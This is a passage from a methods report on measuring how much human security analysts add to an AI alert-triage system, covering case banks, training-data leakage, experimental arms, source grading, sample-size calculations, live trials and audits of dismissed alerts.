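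| Radiology | Expert panel | No definitive test | The panel sees later evidence and can call a case unresolved |
| Forecasting | Questions whose answers come later | The AI may already contain the answer | The attack must begin after the model's release |
| Inventory control | Control over which results people see | Feedback that depends on people's decisions | Every analyst sees results for the same practice cases |
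| Inventory control | A language model in the person's role | A second review may help whoever does it | The second AI also gets the analyst's context |
| Courts | Randomisation when some outcomes stay hidden | Blocked or closed cases have no visible outcome | The team randomises human review, and only for low-harm alerts |

### Building a bank of cases

A case is a decision that someone had to make at a particular time, together with the evidence available then. The best cases involve questions that later evidence can settle, such as whether a file was malicious or whether attackers exploited a software flaw within 30 days. Questions about which government ordered an attack are less suitable, because the answer may never become public.

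A team could build the bank in four steps:

1. Draw alerts at random from one period, including alerts that analysts closed. A bank made up only of investigated alerts would leave out most missed threats.
2. Add extra real threats, and record how common threats are in everyday work so that the results can be reweighted.
3. Restore the evidence as it stood when the decision was due.
4. Ask three experts who have the later evidence, but haven't seen the AI's answer, to label each case a threat, harmless or unresolved.

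Records change, so the team should restore the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision. For example, a list that marks an internet address as malicious today may not have done so on the day of the alert. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the use of such later information feature leakage and recommends reconstructing the data exactly as it stood at the time.

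The experts won't resolve every case, but the team can still calculate bounds on the human marginal value. Suppose analysts make 1,490 decisions and override the AI on 104. The panel finds 70 of these overrides helpful and 24 harmful, and can't resolve the other 10. The human marginal value would be 2.4 percentage points if all 10 were harmful and 3.8 points if all 10 were helpful. Unresolved cases in which the analyst agreed with the AI don't affect the result.

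Replayed attacks are another source of cases. A team carries out an attack on a test network, records the traces and mixes them with normal activity, so it knows the right answer without a panel. Kriesten, Thinyane and Ormrod built a training game this way by combining two real attacks into one scenario about a satellite supply chain (*Measures, Metrics, and a Scale for Appraisal of Cyber Threat Intelligence-Informed Decision-Making*). But replays may be tidier than real intrusions, so the team should report results for replayed and real cases separately.

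### Keeping answers out of the AI's training data

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) study temporal leakage, which occurs when researchers ask a model to predict events that its training data already describe. A news report about the outcome is enough to cause leakage, even if the model never saw the exact question.

Even a faint trace of the outcome can inflate a score. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves a probability part of the way towards the true outcome:

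estimate with leakage = (1 − w) × estimate without leakage + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and leakage moves the model's estimate a fraction w of the way to the outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the squared error by (1 − w)². For example, if a model without leakage would give a 30% chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and they do, its squared error would be 0.49. With w at 0.5, the estimate becomes 65% and the squared error falls to about 0.12, a reduction of 75%. Even with w at 0.3, the reduction is 51%.

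In this model, leakage inflates scores most when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Famous intrusions meet both conditions, and researchers are likely to think of them first.

Leakage makes people appear to add less. Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of cases without leakage, and an analyst corrects 25% of its errors and spoils 2.5% of its right answers. Her marginal value is 3 points (5 − 2). If memorised outcomes raise the AI's accuracy to 90% and she behaves the same way, her marginal value falls to 0.25 points (2.5 − 2.25).

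A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised any outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which would have been counted as leakage under the check. Models have legitimate knowledge about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

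Using only cases that the training data can't contain is safer, but a model's stated cutoff doesn't reliably identify them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that some developers' cutoff dates cover only the main training data, and later training can add newer information. It treats the model's release date as the latest possible cutoff, unless the developer later updates the model's standing instructions. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting systems, also excludes questions that were already open at the cutoff, because early reports may have hinted at the answer. Each intrusion used as a case should therefore begin after the release of every model in the study, including the second AI.

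This rule leaves few cases. If a company releases a model in June and the study starts in October, the attacks must have begun within those four months, but long enough ago for investigators to know what happened. Unpublished cases and replayed attacks can provide more cases. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of AI systems that look for security weaknesses, contains 208 publicly listed flaws and 83 that are unlisted or undisclosed. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of these 291 flaws were undisclosed, unlisted or published after the model's cutoff.

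If a team must use older cases, it can estimate the leakage with two methods from Zhang and Stadie. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one whose training data contain none of the outcomes. Both methods found leakage planted in test models, and neither found any in a clean one. However, they need many cases on both sides of the cutoff and can miss small effects.

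The case bank is also usable only for a limited time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can reach later models indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. The team should keep the cases on its own systems and replace them when it changes models.

### Freezing the AI's answers and assigning the arms

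Before the analysts start, the team runs the AI on every case and stores its answers, so that all analysts work with the same system even if the supplier updates the model during the study. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run each case several times, show analysts the first answer and report how much the others varied. The team also needs a separate set of cases to choose the cut-off that turns the AI's scores into decisions.

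The AI should have the same sources it would have in normal use, but internet access would let it look up the outcome. The team can instead give it a saved copy of the threat reports and databases available on the day of the decision. Without that copy, the AI would perform worse than it does in normal use, and the analysts would appear to add more than they do. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems on threat research, notes that language models often lack such up-to-date knowledge.

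The study then has four arms:

- **AI-alone:** the stored answers are the decisions.
- **Human-with-AI:** analysts see the AI's answer when they open the case, as they would at work.
- **Human-alone:** analysts see the same evidence without the AI's answer.
- **Second AI:** another model makes the final decision, once after reading the first AI's answer and once separately.

Each analyst works both with and without the AI, on different cases in random order. If the main question is whether to keep analysts on the queue, the human-alone arm can be smaller than the human-with-AI arm, because human marginal value doesn't depend on human-alone results. A team deciding whether to buy the AI system should make the two arms equal in size.

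Using the AI may still influence how an analyst judges the next case without it, so the team should repeat the radiology researchers' check and separately analyse the cases each analyst judged before switching arms.

### Showing or withholding the analyst's context

For a random half of the cases in each human arm, the analyst also receives context that the first AI lacks, such as a list of travelling staff, a note about planned maintenance or a message from an account's owner. As in the radiology experiment, comparing these cases with the rest shows whether the context helps and whether it still helps once she sees the AI's answer.

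The team should also give this context to the second AI. If the context raises an analyst's marginal value from 0 to 3 points, and the second AI gains the same 3 points from reading it, the company could get that value by connecting the travel list to the AI. An analyst's lasting advantage is access to facts that are hard to supply this way, such as what she learns by phoning the account's owner. Saved case files can't reproduce that phone call, so the offline study may understate what she adds.

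Differences between paid intelligence services can also create private information. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite research that found minimal overlap between the warning signs supplied by two commercial providers, even for the same attackers. If an analyst subscribes to one service and the AI uses another, part of what she adds comes from her subscription.

Kriesten and colleagues show why the team should decide at random who receives context. In their game, players chose whether to consult threat intelligence before each decision. The researchers publish the counts for five players:

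| | Good or neutral decisions | Bad decisions | Share good or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used threat intelligence | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| Did not use it | 23 | 19 | 55% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, appears to show that intelligence helps, but players may have consulted it at easier points in the game, or the better players may have consulted it more often. One player consulted intelligence for just one of 11 decisions and got a perfect score on the measure of how effectively people use it.

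### Varying the quality of sources

Intelligence services grade their reports with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter rates the source and a number rates the information. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) sets out both scales:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
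|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. A grade of F or 6 does not mean that a report is bad. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) explains that a source with no reporting history must receive an F, even though it may deserve trust.

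Users don't always interpret the grades consistently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw differently graded reports about two camps and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for each combination of grades. In about a third of cases, the probabilities didn't support the captain's earlier choice, because they were equal or favored the other camp.

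People who assign grades also tend to choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, although they are instructed to rate the source and the information separately. Researchers disagree about whether conflicting grades such as A5 are harder to interpret consistently, because the answer depends on how they score inconsistency.

van Gerwen and colleagues point out another weakness. A source may be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, but a single letter can't show this. They also describe an experiment in which experts judged fabricated threat intelligence to be as true as authentic reports.

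To test how well analysts use the grades, the team needs each grade to correspond to a known probability that a report is true. It could write a true and a false version of a short report for each case, then choose between them at random so that reports graded B2 are true 80% of the time and reports graded D4 are true 55% of the time. The team would tell analysts these rates beforehand.

The team can then compare their answers with the best possible ones. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance that an alert is a real threat, and a report indicates that it is. If the report is independent of the AI's evidence and equally accurate for threats and harmless alerts, a B2 report should raise the probability to 63%, and a D4 report should raise it only to 34%. An analyst who gives the same answer in both cases isn't using the report's grade.

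The team could also show half the analysts only the grades and the other half both grades and percentages. Van Gerwen and colleagues review evidence that numbers work better than verbal labels when people need to estimate probabilities. However, in one study they cite, numbers made less experienced analysts overconfident.

If the AI would receive graded reports at work, it must receive the same graded reports in the experiment, so the team has to store a separate answer for each version of a case. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests how a source's credibility affects language models when facts conflict. The conflicting facts are equally plausible, so differences in the models' answers can be attributed to the source. The team can do the same by keeping a report's wording fixed and changing only its grade. This shows whether the grade changes the AI's answer, but not whether the change is an improvement.

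### Fixing the feedback and the main measure

Before the scored cases, every analyst works through the same 20 practice cases and sees the result of each one. The team also tells them how common threats are in the study, how often the AI is right and how heavily each kind of error counts. Nobody sees results during the scored cases, so one analyst can't learn more than another by escalating more alerts. The study therefore measures what analysts add after brief practice, not what they might add after months of working with the system.

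The team then pre-registers the study, which means publishing or depositing its plan before collecting data. The plan specifies one primary measure, such as human marginal value in percentage points of right decisions, because a team that tries ten measures and reports the best one can easily mistake chance for skill. The plan also fixes the AI's cut-off, the reweighting, the treatment of unresolved cases and the rules for excluding participants.

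Accuracy isn't always the best measure. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an AI system that predicted crime in Washington DC accurately, but its high-risk area covered the whole downtown pedestrian zone, so police couldn't act on it. Officers planning searches for roadside bombs in Iraq found systems with around 30% accuracy more useful when those systems accounted for uncertainty. A team should therefore score the decision someone has to make, such as which three servers to patch tonight, and penalize needless action.

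### How many cases and analysts

Suppose the team expects helpful overrides on 5% of cases and harmful overrides on 2%, giving a human marginal value of 3 percentage points. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this effect, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none. If it compares the AI's answer with the analyst's final answer on the same cases, the number of cases needed is

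(1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² ÷ d²

where s is the total share of overrides, 0.07, and d is the difference between helpful and harmful ones, 0.03. The result is about 610 cases.

If the team uses different cases for the AI-alone and human-with-AI arms, it needs about 2,630 cases in each arm, assuming the AI alone is right 80% of the time and the analyst with the AI 83%. Using the same cases in both arms helps because the 93% of cases on which the two answers agree cancel out of the comparison. With separate cases, chance differences in difficulty between the arms can hide the effect.

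The figure of 610 assumes that every decision is independent, but some analysts may consistently make better overrides than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one analyst's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than results from different analysts) to 1 (identical). With 30 cases per analyst and a correlation of 0.05, the team must multiply the sample by 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, which gives about 1,490 cases and 50 analysts.

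Small effects soon become impractical to detect:

| Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides | Human marginal value | Cases if all are independent | Cases at 30 per analyst | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | +4 | 290 | 720 | 24 |
| 5% | 2% | +3 | 610 | 1,490 | 50 |
| 3% | 2% | +1 | 3,920 | 9,610 | 320 |

These figures also assume that each case goes to only one analyst. A team with a small bank of cases would have to reuse them, and decisions on the same case tend to be alike. With 300 cases and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions on the same case, the team would need about 1,790 decisions from 60 analysts, or about six analysts per case.

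Testing the value of context takes more data. Suppose the team wants to show that context raises an analyst's marginal value from 0 to 3 points, and analysts override the AI on 7% of cases with or without context. The team would need about 1,210 decisions in each condition, before allowing for differences between analysts. Adding source grades would divide the sample further. With only 50 analysts, the team should first compare the arms, then test context and source grades in later studies.

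Unequal costs change the calculation again. Suppose 1% of alerts are real threats and missing one costs as much as 20 false alarms. Helpful overrides occur on 5% of alerts, and threats that the AI missed make up 0.2 percentage points of that. Harmful overrides occur on 2%, and threats that the AI caught make up 0.1 points. The other helpful overrides remove false alarms, and the other harmful ones add them. With the everyday mix of alerts in the bank, the team needs about 4,130 cases to detect the cost saving, because a few threats account for much of the result. If threats make up 30% of the bank and the team reweights the results, it needs only about 430. Both figures assume that decisions are independent.

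A drawback of the smaller sample is that analysts who see a threat in nearly every third case may become more suspicious than they are at work. Giving some analysts the proportion of threats they normally see would test for this.

### A live study with low-harm alerts

Unlike the offline study, a live study can show how analysts behave on a busy shift, when they can phone colleagues but also have hundreds of alerts waiting. The team first chooses alerts for which a mistake would do little damage, such as signs of unwanted advertising software on laptops that hold no sensitive data. It then randomly assigns each alert to the AI alone or to the AI with an analyst who can change its decision.

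The team should randomly assign whole incidents instead of single alerts. One infected laptop can trigger 20 alerts, and if an analyst reviews ten of them, what she finds will affect how the company handles the others. The team should also agree in advance on when to stop the experiment, for example after the AI closes an alert for an incident that leads to any loss of data.

In the earlier example of randomised review, the analyst prevented 28 errors per 1,000 alerts. A trial would need about 2,230 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and more if the alerts come in clusters.

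The team can estimate her marginal value more precisely by investigating the alerts on which she overrode the AI. Suppose she reviews 10,000 alerts, closes 450 that the AI would have escalated and escalates 250 that it would have closed. Investigators already examine the 250 she escalated. If they also examine the 450 she closed, the team will know how many of her overrides helped and how many did harm. It doesn't need to know the truth about the other 9,300, because she and the AI made the same decision on them.

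The investigators shouldn't know which alerts she overrode, so the team should mix the 450 with other closed alerts. If she knows that someone checks every override, she may override fewer alerts. Telling her only that someone checks a share of all closed alerts would reduce this effect.

The AI-alone group is still useful because it shows effects that overrides can't reveal. Human review may delay the response to an alert, or investigators may take an alert more seriously when a colleague has escalated it. Comparing the groups on response time, labour and later incidents measures these effects.

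The live study's main weakness is that it covers only low-harm alerts. An analyst may add more when an attack is serious because she takes greater care, or less because serious attackers hide better. The offline study includes serious cases, but its participants know that nothing is at stake. If the two studies disagree about low-harm alerts, the team has reason to doubt the offline result for serious alerts as well.

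### Auditing dismissed alerts

To estimate how many threats both the analysts and the AI missed, the team has to investigate a random sample of the alerts that both dismissed. Suppose there are 10,000 such alerts, and the team investigates 500 and finds 5 real threats. That is 1% of the sample, which implies about 100 missed threats among the 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 30 to 230, because the estimate is based on only 5 threats.

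If the audit had found no threats, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 70 threats among the 10,000. The estimate also assumes that investigators recognise every threat they examine. If they recognise only 80%, the 5 they found imply about 125 missed threats.

An audit of 500 dismissed alerts per group is too small to compare the two groups in the live study reliably. Suppose each group has 10,000 dismissed alerts, and investigators find 5 threats in the sample from the AI-alone group and 3 in the sample from the group with an analyst. The estimated totals are 100 and 60 missed threats, but the range for the second is roughly 10 to 170, which overlaps most of the range for the first.

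The team can make better use of the same labour by auditing doubtful alerts more often. Suppose the AI was unsure about 400 of the 10,000 dismissed alerts, and investigators audit 200 of these and 300 of the other 9,600. Each threat they find counts as 2 if it was among the doubtful alerts and as 32 if it was among the rest. If they find 4 threats among the doubtful alerts and 1 among the rest, the estimate is 40 missed threats (4 × 2 + 1 × 32). Most of that total comes from a single alert, so the estimate is precise only if nearly all missed threats are among the doubtful alerts.

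### Using isolated test environments

When an analyst blocks a file, the team can run a copy in a sandbox, a computer isolated from the company's own systems, to see what the file would have done. If it starts encrypting documents or contacting a known criminal server, blocking it was right. This reveals some outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden.

A file that does nothing in a sandbox may still be malicious. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. Other malware acts only on a particular company's network or needs a server that the attackers have since switched off. A sandbox also can't show what a human intruder would have done next with a stolen password.

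Such failures can reverse the result. Suppose analysts block 100 files that the AI would have allowed. Of these, 60 are malicious, but the sandbox triggers harmful behaviour in only 42. A team that treats the other 58 as harmless would count 42 helpful overrides and 58 harmful ones, a net loss of 16. The correct counts are 60 and 40, a net gain of 20.

The team can estimate how often the sandbox fails by running known malicious files in it. If 70% of them show harmful behaviour, the team can divide the 42 by 0.7 to get an estimate of 60. But known files may be easier to trigger than new ones. The expert panel should therefore treat the sandbox result as one piece of evidence, and can also examine the file's code and reports from other companies.

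### Opponents who adapt

A bank of past cases tests analysts against methods that attackers used months ago. *Adversary Brains* (2026), which develops descriptions of attackers that language models can match against evidence, notes that outdated descriptions need to be linked to their successors. As attackers change, an AI system that relies on old patterns may miss more attacks. An analyst may then add more, but only if she detects the change before the system does.

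*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) identifies three common causes of failure in language models: misleading correlations, contradictory knowledge and difficulty generalizing to new situations. A team could label its cases by these causes and check where analysts correct the AI. If most of the analysts' helpful overrides involve new situations, their contribution is likely to grow when attackers change methods. If most involve contradictory reports, better sorting of sources might replace much of that contribution.

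A more direct test would use skilled colleagues as attackers. For several weeks, they would try to evade detection on two test networks, one monitored by the AI alone and the other by the AI with an analyst, and learn from each attempt. Suppose the AI alone detects 80% of attacks in the first week and 70% in the last, while the AI with an analyst detects 83% and then 79%. The analyst's marginal value on these attacks has risen from 3 to 9 percentage points. A study that ended after one week would have found only the 3-point difference. However, colleagues may not think like criminals, and a few weeks of attacks by one group is a small sample.

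Attackers can also distort the live study by adapting. If an analyst blocks an attacker, the attacker may change its tools before trying again, and the next attack may be assigned to the AI-alone group. The AI would face a harder attack because the analyst succeeded, which would make her marginal value look larger than it is. Assigning all alerts from a suspected attacker to the same group would reduce this problem, but the team often won't know that two attacks are connected until afterwards.
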